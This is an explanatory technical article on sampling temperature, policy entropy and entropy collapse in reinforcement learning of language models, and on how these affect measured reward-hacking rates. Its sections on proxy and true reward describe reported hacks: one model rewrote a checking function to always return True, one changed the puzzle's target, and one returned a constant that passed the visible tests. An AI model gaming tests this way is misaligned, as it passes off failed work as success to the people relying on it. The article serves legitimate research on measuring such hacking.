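# Sampling temperature, entropy collapse and measured reward-hacking rates in reinforcement learning of language models

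## What sampling temperature, policy entropy and hacking rates are

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model attempts a task, then a program or a second model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily score the answers. Each complete attempt sampled during training is called a rollout.

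The model trains on text it generates itself, so it can only learn from behaviour that appears in these rollouts. Their variety depends partly on the sampling temperature, a number that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Entropy is the usual measure of this variety.

Scoring programs have faults, so a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for instance by rewriting the tests that grade its code. This is called reward hacking, and researchers measure it as a hacking rate, roughly the share of attempts that cheat. During training, temperature affects whether the model ever tries a way of cheating and gets rewarded for it. During testing, temperature can change the hacking rate even though the model's weights stay the same.

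### From logits to probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The sampling temperature T comes in just before that, as a number that divides every logit:

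p_i(T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities, p_i. For any other temperature there is a shortcut that needs no logits:

p_i(T) is proportional to p_i^(1/T)

To apply a sampling temperature T, one can raise each of the model's ordinary probabilities to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose a model has only three candidates for the next token, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

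| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

(The last row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token. Token A is seven times as likely as token C at T = 1, about 26 times as likely at 0.6, and about five times as likely at 1.2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. As T increases without limit, the probabilities of all three tokens approach one third.

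These small shifts in token probabilities compound, because the probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model faced this three-way choice ten times in a row, it would pick token A every time in about 3% of rollouts at T = 1 and in about 22% at T = 0.6. The effect is smaller in real text, where the model is nearly certain at most positions, but lower temperatures still produce more rollouts that are nearly identical.

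Any temperature above zero leaves every token possible, but top-p sampling, which many experiments use alongside it, removes some. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.95, and with temperature applied first as is usual, token C survives at T = 1 because A and B together reach only 0.90. At T = 0.6 they reach 0.97, so C is discarded. If C were the first word of an exploit (a particular way of getting the reward without doing the task), no number of rollouts at T = 0.6 would produce the exploit starting with C.

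### Entropy, with and without the temperature

The last column of the table is the entropy of each distribution, −Σ p_i ln p_i, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. For three tokens, its maximum is ln 3, about 1.10, which occurs when all three are equally likely.

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over what it writes next. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the standard definition of policy entropy in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. They compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position of a response, average over the positions, and then average over responses and prompts. Their formula contains no temperature, so it describes the distribution at T = 1. In the example, policy entropy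 is 0.80 regardless of the sampling temperature.

The entropy of the distribution that the sampler draws from is a different quantity, 0.48 at T = 0.6 and 0.88 at T = 1.2. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a study of training for mathematics and code, calls this temperature-adjusted entropy. Its training runs began with values of about 0.15, 0.26 and 0.4 at temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. Temperature alone can produce such a gap, so these values don't by themselves show a difference in the model's confidence.

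In practice, even policy entropy depends partly on the sampling temperature. Experimenters estimate it on text the model has generated, and text generated at T = 0.6 contains more predictable passages than text generated at T = 1. Two estimates of policy entropy are therefore strictly comparable only if their rollouts used the same sampling settings.

For a given set of logits, entropy always increases with temperature unless all the logits are equal, so exactly one temperature produces each achievable entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a binary search to find the temperature that gives a target entropy, computing entropy over only the 512 most likely tokens to save work. The same property lets researchers compare two models at equal entropy instead of equal temperature.

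### One step of GRPO

Much of the research on reasoning models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for GRPO in the open-source library TRL, breaks the algorithm into stages that are easy to follow with a small example.

Take one prompt, say a programming problem. The model writes a group of rollouts for it, eight by default in TRL. A scoring program gives each rollout a reward, for instance 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, which expresses how much better it did than the rest of its group:

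advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing rollout then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Some implementations use a slightly larger standard deviation, which makes these advantages a little smaller. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, regardless of which line of code earned the reward. The algorithm then updates the weights to raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens with a negative one.

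If all eight rollouts fail, each reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The rewards then don't change the weights. The same happens if all eight pass, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group.

Other terms in the training objective could still move the weights. The original GRPO includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model. Hugging Face notes that TRL leaves this penalty out by default because several recent studies found it inessential. TRL does log the fraction of samples whose group shows no spread in reward. This fraction is worth watching alongside entropy because near-identical rollouts tend to earn identical rewards, so a loss of variety can leave the algorithm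 with too little signal to learn from. Xu and colleagues saw policy entropy fall almost to zero in ordinary GRPO training, a pattern known as entropy collapse.

### Proxy reward, true reward and the hacking rate

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes reward hacking unusually easy to define. The model must solve a number puzzle by combining 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each once, to reach 57. The puzzle comes as two Python files: solution.py, which holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and test.py, which holds the code that checks the answer. The model must return both files and can change either.

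The model trains on a proxy reward, which is 1 if the returned test.py accepts the answer, and a small additional reward for correct formatting. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues define a hack as a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

Their models found two main exploits. One model, after failing to solve the puzzle above, rewrote the checking function so that it always returned True. A smaller model instead changed the target from 57 to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

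Suppose one of the two passing rollouts in the GRPO example's group of eight is an honest solution and the other is a hack. Both get an advantage of +1.73, because the advantage formula takes only the proxy reward as input. If the hack were the only rollout to pass, its advantage would rise to about +2.65. An exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly when it appears alone on a problem that the model cannot otherwise solve. Once all eight rollouts hack, the advantages are zero again, so the reward does not push the model back towards honest solutions.

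Because the definition goes by outcomes, a rollout that disables the tests but also happens to contain a correct expression counts as a success. Someone who cares about tampering itself would want to count edits to test.py separately.

Most tasks have no exact true reward. When Khalifa and colleagues moved to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, they showed the model up to three tests per problem, hid the others, and had a second language model judge whether each solution cheated. In one hack, a trained model had to write a function that returns the largest proper divisor of a number. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model's function returned 1 for every input. But a sincere attempt with a bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so failing the hidden tests does not prove that a solution is a hack. The judge's verdicts agreed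 moderately to substantially with those of human annotators, so any hacking rate based on them contains some error.

A hacking rate is the share of sampled attempts that are hacks, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which attempts are in the denominator. For HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues divide by the number of attempts that pass the visible tests. They argue that attempts that fail those tests reveal nothing about hacking, and that counting them would make a very weak model appear not to hack. For the number puzzle, they report a rate without stating its denominator.

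Hacks can defensibly be counted as a share of all attempts or of passing attempts, but the two rates can change differently. Suppose 1,000 attempts include 150 hacks, 350 honest solutions and 500 failures. The hacking rate is 15% of all attempts and 30% of passing ones. If a higher temperature makes a fifth of the hacks and a fifth of the honest solutions fail, 120 hacks and 280 honest solutions remain. The first rate drops to 12%, while the second stays at 30%. The first rate measures how often a user would meet a hack. The second comes closer to measuring how the model gets its passes, but it relies on a small, noisy sample when passes are rare.

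A third figure, the any-of-k hacking rate, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is a hack. It can be far higher than the others. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of being a hack, eight attempts per task would produce at least one hack on 57% of tasks. Real hacks cluster on particular tasks, which lowers the figure.

### Where a temperature enters

An experiment of this kind has three places for a temperature, and nothing forces the three values to agree.

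The sampling temperature used to generate rollouts affects which attempts the algorithm scores. TRL, an open-source training library, sets it to 1.0 by default, and the *best practices* guide for verl, another such library, recommends the same value.

**Computing log-probabilities in the loss.** To update the weights, the training code must compute the probability of each sampled token. If the sampler divided the logits by 0.6 and the loss does not, they use different probabilities. Token C in the example was sampled 3% of the time, but the loss gives it a probability of 10%. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states formally that rollouts at any temperature other than 1 come from a different policy than the one in an unscaled loss. Training is then no longer strictly "on-policy", which means training on samples from the same policy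 that is being updated.

The usual remedy is to divide the logits by the rollout temperature in the loss too. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reconstructs an early OpenAI codebase, lists this among the details that matter. In an informal test without this step, KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The test is weak evidence, but the case for the correction rests mainly on the algebra.

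The remedy also changes the logged entropy. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the TRL code behind the manual page, divides the logits by the temperature before calculating log-probabilities and entropy. The curve labelled "entropy" therefore shows temperature-adjusted entropy, and runs at temperatures 0.6 and 1.0 would start at different heights even with identical weights.

**Evaluation.** The evaluation temperature applies when someone tests a finished model or a checkpoint. TRL's trainer has one temperature setting and reuses it for its built-in evaluation. The library verl has a separate evaluation setting. Its *Config Explanation* sets this to 0 with sampling switched off, although the best-practices guide advises a value above 0 to avoid repetitive reasoning. A hacking rate logged during training could therefore come from random sampling in one library and greedy decoding in the other,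 without either researcher having chosen it. Researchers also commonly use different temperatures for training and evaluation on purpose. Zhao and colleagues, for example, train at 1.0 and evaluate at 0.6. The choice can affect the measured hacking rate. One model that Khalifa and colleagues trained hacked at a rate of 96.3% under greedy decoding and 85.0% at T = 1.

Part of the reinforcement learning literature also uses "temperature" for the coefficient on an entropy bonus, a term in some training objectives that rewards the model for keeping its distribution spread out. This coefficient changes the model's weights through the gradient, whereas a sampling temperature divides the logits and changes how tokens are drawn from the model's output. In verl the coefficient is a separate setting, entropy_coeff, which verl's *Config Explanation* lists as 0.0, so the bonus is off. Xu and colleagues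 use a coefficient of 0.01 in one of their comparison runs, whereas a sampling temperature of 0.01 would be almost the same as greedy decoding.

TRL also has two "temperatures" for SAPO, an alternative to GRPO. They control how quickly a token's influence on the update fades as its probability moves away from its value at sampling time. Their defaults, 1.0 and 1.05, are easy to mistake for sampling temperatures.

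## Choosing the temperature for training rollouts

Developers have to choose a rollout temperature before they know how the model will respond to training. A sensible approach is to start with a common value, measure the temperature-adjusted entropy, count the groups that contain both passing and failing rollouts, and change the temperature if either number looks wrong. Both measurements need only a batch of rollouts from the starting model, so they take little compute compared with the training run.

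### A starting value and two checks

The usual starting value is 1.0, which is the value suggested in both TRL and verl. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, uses it with eight responses per prompt and a top-p threshold of 0.95. At 1.0, leaving the temperature out of the training script's loss does no harm, because dividing logits by 1 changes nothing. Some researchers use higher values. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) use 1.2 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's study of unusually long training.

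The same temperature can give quite different entropies in different models, because some models are far more certain of their next token than others. One can check a model's entropy at a given temperature by measuring the temperature-adjusted entropy of its responses to a few hundred training prompts. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* recommends a temperature that keeps this entropy around 0.3. For the paper's own model, linear interpolation between the starting entropies at temperatures 0.85 and 1.0 gives an entropy of 0.3 at a temperature of roughly 0.9. The evidence for 0.3 is weak, as the scores below show, so it is safer to use it to avoid extreme values than as an exact target.

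The second check concerns rewards, since GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent rollouts contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a problem half the time, a group of eight rollouts will contain both correct and incorrect answers 99% of the time. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, this drops to 34%.

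When the temperature is too low, all the rollouts come close to the answer that greedy decoding would give, and the pass rate on each problem moves towards 0% or 100%. Suppose a lower temperature raises the pass rate on one problem from 70% to 97%. The chance that a group of eight rollouts is mixed, with both passes and failures, then falls from 94% to 22%. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, suspect that low temperature also does harm in mixed groups. If the rollouts share most of their wording, the update concentrates on a small set of tokens and makes them much more probable, so the next batch is even less varied.

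When the temperature is too high, the model picks unlikely tokens more often, and a long solution has many places where one of them could ruin it. If the extra randomness caused an average of one fatal error per 10,000 tokens, only 37% of 10,000-token solutions would contain none. The pass rate on a hard problem would then fall from 5% to about 2%, and the chance of a group containing both successes and failures would fall from 34% to about 15%. Most groups would consist entirely of failures, some of them incoherent.

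Counting all-passing and all-failing groups separately helps in choosing the temperature. Many all-passing groups together with low entropy are a reason to raise it, and many all-failing groups together with high entropy are a reason to lower it. If entropy is moderate and most groups are still all-passing or all-failing, the problems are probably too easy or too hard, and changing the temperature won't fix that. Before training, He et al. remove problems that the starting model always or never solves.

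They also drop uniform groups during training, as do Liu and colleagues, so in such a setup the count has to be taken before filtering. One reason to drop these groups, according to He and colleagues, is that they increase the relative weight of any entropy bonus or KL penalty in the loss. The count also relies on the proxy reward, so a group of seven failures and one hack also counts as mixed.

### Three comparisons of low and high temperatures

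He et al. compared rollout temperatures of 1.0 and 0.6 on an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model, Skywork-OR1, using only mathematics problems. Each training step used 64 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens. They tested both models on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at a temperature of 0.6. The run at 1.0 scored lower in the early steps but improved more by the end, while the run at 0.6 learned more slowly.

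Both runs used adaptive entropy control, which adjusts the coefficient of an entropy bonus during training. The method keeps a stored coefficient c, starting at 0, and compares the current entropy e with a target at every step k:

c_(k+1) = c_k + Δ if e_k is below the target, and c_k − Δ if it is above

α_k = c_k if e_k is at or below the target, and 0 otherwise

Here α is the coefficient that the loss uses. He et al. set the target to 0.2 and Δ to 0.005. If entropy stays at 0.15 for ten steps, c rises from 0 to 0.05. Once entropy passes 0.2, the bonus switches off and c falls by 0.005 per step until entropy drops below the target again. As written, the rule lets c become negative if entropy stays above the target for long enough. When entropy then drops below the target, the term would push it down further instead of raising it. The loss function requires a nonnegative coefficient, so a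 reimplementation should keep c from falling below zero.

The experiment used entropy control to maintain a floor of around 0.2 at both temperatures, so it doesn't show how training at 0.6 behaves without that control. He et al. report that at low temperatures, entropy either starts extremely low or falls to near zero within about 100 steps, and learning slows and then stalls. The model was in this low-entropy state from the start with mathematics data and reached it quickly with code data.

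*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* has the most detailed numbers. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics at three temperatures, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens and no entropy bonus in the objective. Each resulting model was then tested at a temperature of 0.6 on two years of the AIME and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Rollout temperature | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | Entropy from start to end |
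|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 | – |
| 0.6 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 | 0.15, then below 0.2 throughout |
| 0.85 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 | 0.26 to 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 | 0.4 to 0.22 |

The evidence against 0.6 is fairly clear, especially on AIME 2025, where it scores more than four points below both other settings. The evidence for choosing 0.85 over 1.0 is weaker. Their AIME 2025 scores are nearly equal, and the 2.3-point gap on AIME 2024 is a little over twice what sampling noise would typically produce (each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7). That noise estimate covers only repeated testing of one model, not differences between training runs.

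The table also shows a weakness in the 0.3 rule. Entropy rose through 0.3 in the run at temperature 0.85 and fell through it in the run at 1.0, so both runs spent time near the recommended value, and only the direction of change clearly separates them. Early rewards were roughly 3–4% worse at 1.0 than at 0.85. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* conjectures that entropy fell at 1.0 because these weaker rewards may have pushed the model towards safer, more predictable answers. The rule comes from "multiple trials", so it is a reasonable starting point, but other models may well do best at a different entropy.

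Liu and colleagues tested temperature at two stages of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. In the early test, with 16 rollouts per prompt, a temperature of 0.6 made training unstable, and both the average reward and the AIME 2024 score fell significantly. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook the run at 0.6. This result is more convincing because each run's reward was measured on rollouts at its own temperature, which puts the run at 1.2 at a disadvantage.

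In the late test, run after extensive training when the model was already strong, higher temperatures again gave better reward progress and steadier validation scores. The report doesn't give the temperature values. Liu and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the model. They also found that a high temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it, so other controls are still needed even with a good starting temperature.

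The three studies agree that 0.6, a common evaluation temperature, is too low for training. They disagree on how high to go, and other experiments don't settle it. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. Average accuracy rose with temperature, from 27.7% to 28.9% to 29.4% for the smaller model and from 37.6% to 38.5% to 39.6% for the larger. But they tested each model at its own training temperature, so these scores mix the effects of training and evaluation temperature. In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested everything at 1.0 and found no clear order among training temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, with average scores of 42.0%, 41.6% and 42.6%. In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried a range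 of temperatures and found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained satisfactorily only below 1.4.

Short trial runs are a poor way to choose a temperature. In the experiments on Skywork-OR1 and in NVIDIA's early test, the higher-temperature run looked worse at first and better later. In the AceReason comparison, however, the run at 1.0 had lower early rewards than the run at 0.85 and stayed behind on most benchmarks. Zhuang and colleagues also warn that a temperature that looks good early can lead to collapse later.

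All these comparisons measured task performance, and none measured hacking rates. The temperature that gives the highest accuracy may not give the fewest hacks, because more varied rollouts may turn up exploits as well as solutions.

### Why the loss needs the sampling temperature

A policy-gradient update estimates how the average reward would change if the weights changed slightly. The estimate is correct only if the log-probabilities in the loss come from the distribution that produced the rollouts. In the three-token example, a loss computed from unscaled logits gave token C a probability of 0.10, but the sampler at T = 0.6 picked it with probability 0.03.

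Let q_j be the probability with which the sampler picks token j, and p_j the probability that the loss assigns to it. If every sample gets the same positive weight, the average push on the logit of token j is proportional to

q_j − p_j

When the sampling and loss temperatures match, the push is zero for every token, so only differences in reward can change the policy. With sampling at 0.6 and an unscaled loss, the push is +0.16 for token A, −0.09 for B and −0.07 for C. Training would then make A more likely and B and C less likely even if all three earned the same reward. Sampling at 1.2 reverses the signs, so training flattens the policy.

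Zhao and colleagues train only on rollouts that are correct and short, using an ordinary supervised loss, so every example has positive weight. At rollout temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, responses became far too short and accuracy declined or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising and training never converged. They attribute these failures to the mismatch between the rollout temperature and the loss, and recommend a temperature of exactly 1.0. That advice is sound for a loss without a temperature, but their results aren't evidence against using 0.85 or 1.2 in a run that scales the loss correctly.

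GRPO is less prone to this drift because the advantages in a group add up to zero. The rollouts' contributions to the drift largely cancel at positions where they share the same preceding text, but not after they diverge.

GRPO has another weak point in its loss, which usually contains the ratio of a token's probability under the current weights to its probability when the model sampled it. The algorithm clips how much a token can gain once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the training code takes the old probability from the sampler at T = 0.6 and computes the new one without a temperature. The ratio for token C is then about 3 before any training. If C appears in a rollout with a positive advantage, clipping removes its update entirely. If the advantage is negative, clipping doesn't apply, and the penalty is about three times too strong. The mistake therefore disadvantages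 the rare tokens that exploration depends on. If the code computes both probabilities without the temperature, the ratio starts at 1 and the error doesn't show up in the clipping statistics.

Dang and colleagues avoid this by using the sampling temperature in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. When the temperature changes from token to token, the code has to store each value. Zhou and colleagues save the temperatures with the rollout and divide the logits by the same values when they recompute the probabilities.

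Another approach is to compute the loss at T = 1 and correct for the difference from the sampling temperature. *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses truncated importance sampling, which weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the policy being trained to its probability under the sampler, and caps the weight. The cap limits the damage from very rare tokens but leaves part of the mismatch uncorrected. Importance weighting aims to improve the model as sampled at T = 1, whereas a loss computed at the sampling temperature improves the model as sampled at that temperature.

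Top-p sampling makes the sampler's probabilities differ from those in an ordinary loss even at T = 1, and matching the temperature doesn't correct this. With a threshold of 0.95, the difference at any one position is small because the discarded tokens hold at most 5% of the probability.

### Alternatives to one fixed temperature

A fixed temperature applies the same randomness to the word that decides how to attack a problem and to a digit in the middle of a sum. Yang and colleagues argue that variety matters most near the beginning of a response. In one test they branched a model's solutions at different points and took a majority vote over the results, and early branches gave better answers than late ones. Their training method therefore starts each response hot and cools it as the text grows. The temperature of token t is

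τ_t = max(1 + τ_max − e^(t/d), τ_min)

Yang and colleagues set τ_max to 1.2 and, for their smaller models, τ_min to 0.1. The method holds the first few tokens at 1.0, since models often open with set phrases. The constant d, which controls how fast the temperature falls, begins at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step because responses tend to get longer. By this formula, the temperature reaches its floor after 19 tokens at the start of training, so most of an early rollout is almost greedy. By step 100, it reaches the floor after about 390 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, such a low floor produced plausible but wrong solutions, so Yang and colleagues raised it to 0.8.

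In their training curves, models trained with annealing solved a larger share of problems at least once in 16 attempts than models trained at fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2. The advantage shrank when they increased the number of rollouts per prompt to 16. Zhou and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, found almost no gain from annealing over a fixed temperature of 1.2.

Zhuang and colleagues propose using several temperatures for the same prompt, for example 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 within one group, to come close to the best single temperature without searching for it. In GRPO, this could also make training favour the kind of text that low temperatures produce, because the cooler rollouts in a group will tend to receive the positive advantages if they pass more often.

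To encourage exploration, Zhuang and colleagues switch between two temperatures within a response. The sampler compares the entropy at each position with that of recent tokens and uses the higher temperature where the model is relatively uncertain. Average accuracy rose to 26.7%, compared with 24.6% at a fixed temperature of 1.2 and 23.1% at a fixed 1.0. But the model solved only 40.5% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% at a fixed 1.2, a difference of about four of the exam's 30 problems. The untrained model solved 44.4%.

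The remaining methods learn the temperature from rewards. Dang and colleagues keep a probability distribution over ten candidate temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5 and draw one for each training step. Afterward, they calculate how likely each rollout would have been at every candidate. A rollout with a positive advantage raises the scores of the temperatures that make it most likely, and one with a negative advantage lowers them. The smoothed scores become the new distribution. The method needs no extra rollouts. In their experiment, the temperature settled around 1.3 after a warm-up and then drifted down.

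Zhou and colleagues let the temperature change at any token. A small added network reads the model's internal state, decides whether to change the temperature, and if so picks a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. GRPO trains this network and the model in alternation, using the same advantages for both. The trained network used higher temperatures on harder problems and around words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculation. Training the smaller model took 3 hours 29 minutes instead of 3 hours 5 minutes.

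The table compares each method with the fixed temperature that had the highest average in the same experiment. The benchmarks differ between studies, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Method | Experiment by | Model size | Best fixed temperature | Fixed, average accuracy (%) | Method, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing within a response | Zhou and colleagues | 1.7B | 1.2 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
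| Annealing within a response | Zhou and colleagues | 4B | 1.2 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
| Two temperatures, by token entropy | Zhuang and colleagues | 1.5B | 1.2 | 24.6 | 26.7 |
| Learned, one per training step | Dang and colleagues | 1.5B | 1.5 | 42.6 | 44.5 |
| Learned, one per training step | Zhou and colleagues | 1.7B | 1.2 | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| Learned, one per training step | Zhou and colleagues | 4B | 1.2 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
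| Learned, changing within a response | Zhou and colleagues | 1.7B | 1.2 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Learned, changing within a response | Zhou and colleagues | 4B | 1.2 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

Every gain is about two points or less, and each method did best in its proposers' own experiments. Dang and colleagues' method outperformed all the fixed temperatures in their tests but scored lower than a fixed temperature of 1.2 on both models that Zhou and colleagues trained. It also has settings that need tuning. With heavier smoothing of the scores, its average fell from 44.5% to 41.6%, and when it always chose the top-scoring temperature, its average was only 40.9%, below every fixed temperature in the comparison.

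For someone studying reward hacking, a well-chosen fixed temperature is also easier to interpret than a learned one. Zhou and colleagues use their learned temperatures during testing too, so there is no single evaluation temperature to report. Testing at a fixed temperature instead would measure the model under conditions it was not trained in.

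## Why entropy falls during training, and how to read the curve

A high rollout temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it, because the weight updates tend to lower entropy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the change in entropy from one update. The formula explains why entropy usually falls in this kind of training and predicts when it should rise.

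### How one update changes entropy

Consider a single position in the text, where the model gives each possible next token j a probability p_j at T = 1. The entropy there is H = −Σ p_j ln p_j. An update changes each logit z_j by a small amount Δz_j. By the softmax formula, raising z_j increases p_j at a rate of p_j(1 − p_j) and lowers every other probability p_i at a rate of p_i p_j. Putting these rates into the definition of entropy gives

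∂H/∂z_j = −p_j (ln p_j + H)

The average of ln p is −H, so the bracket measures how far token j's log-probability lies above the average. Raising the logit of a token that is already likely lowers entropy, and raising the logit of an unlikely token increases it. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives a covariance:

ΔH ≈ −Σ_j p_j (ln p_j + H) Δz_j = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

The next step is to find Δz. When the model samples token i, a plain policy-gradient update pushes that token's logit by A_i(1 − p_i) and every other logit j by −A_i p_j, where A_i is the advantage. Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, and with advantages that average to zero, the pushes reduce to

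Δz_j = η p_j A_j

where η is the learning rate. The change in entropy is therefore

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, p·A)

In the three-token example, where entropy is 0.80, the effects are as follows.

| Token | Probability | ln p + H | Entropy change if its logit rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | +0.45 | −0.031 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.81 | +0.016 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.50 | +0.015 |

Suppose only token A earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.3 for A and −0.7 for B and C. The logits of A, B and C change by +0.21η, −0.14η and −0.07η, and entropy falls by about 0.099η. If only token C earns the reward, the advantages are −0.1 for A and B and +0.9 for C, and entropy rises by about 0.032η.

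The rise is temporary. If C keeps earning the reward, it eventually becomes the most likely token, and from then on each update lowers entropy. An exploit that begins with an unlikely token should produce the same rise and fall at that position, although an average over thousands of tokens would probably hide it.

The derivation assumes small updates and treats every logit at every position as a separate adjustable number. In a real model, all positions share the same weights, so an update on one sentence also changes the probabilities in others. The derivation also leaves out how an update changes which texts the model later writes.

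Cui and colleagues checked the formula by training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, treating each whole response as one choice. The covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy problems. This makes sense if the model's likely answers are usually its better ones, since rewarding them concentrates the probabilities further.

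Other tests give mixed results on how precise the formula is. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the covariance in five training setups and found that it correlated only weakly with step-to-step changes in entropy. The paper suggests that the optimizer may be responsible, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, whereas language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), however, reports that covariance closely predicted entropy changes between neighbouring checkpoints across six training objectives and two model sizes. The formula is therefore a good guide to the general direction of entropy, but it may not account for an individual jump in the curve.

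### The law linking entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues also found a simple relationship between policy entropy H and validation accuracy R:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The coefficients a and b come from fitting the curve to a training run. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so the predicted ceiling is b − a. The coefficient a sets how much accuracy the model gains as its entropy falls. For example, with a = 0.15 and b = 0.60, predicted accuracy is 35% at an entropy of 0.5, 43% at 0.1 and 45% at zero. A run that has reached an entropy of 0.1 would have less than two percentage points left to gain.

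The experiments covered 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and code. The algorithms were GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME gave the same fitted curve on one model, which suggests that a and b depend mainly on the model and its training data. For the Qwen2.5 family, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

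On average, 73% of the models' total entropy loss and 76% of their total performance gain occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, these figures were 94% and 93%, so an experimenter who first looks at the curve a third of the way through such a run has missed nearly all of the change.

The close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes accuracy to rise. In these runs, both quantities changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a smooth curve could link them even if each simply followed the progress of training. The exponential form is also hard to test at low entropy, because exp(H) is almost a straight line there, differing from 1 + H by at most 0.05 between 0 and 0.3 nats.

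The law also applies only to runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Cui and colleagues describe its predictability as "not arguably universal", and they saw no relationship between entropy and performance once they controlled entropy. Jin and colleagues tested this more directly with the adaptive entropy bonus from Skywork-OR1. They set its target to the model's entropy before training, about 0.37. Entropy dipped and then returned to around that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook the run without the bonus.

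A model can also lose much of its entropy without a corresponding gain in performance, as a Llama model with one billion parameters did in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026). *PaperGuide* (2026), which trains small models to read papers using tools over several turns, reports that the expected link between entropy and performance did not hold for its task. One possible reason is that the tools' outputs add their own uncertainty.

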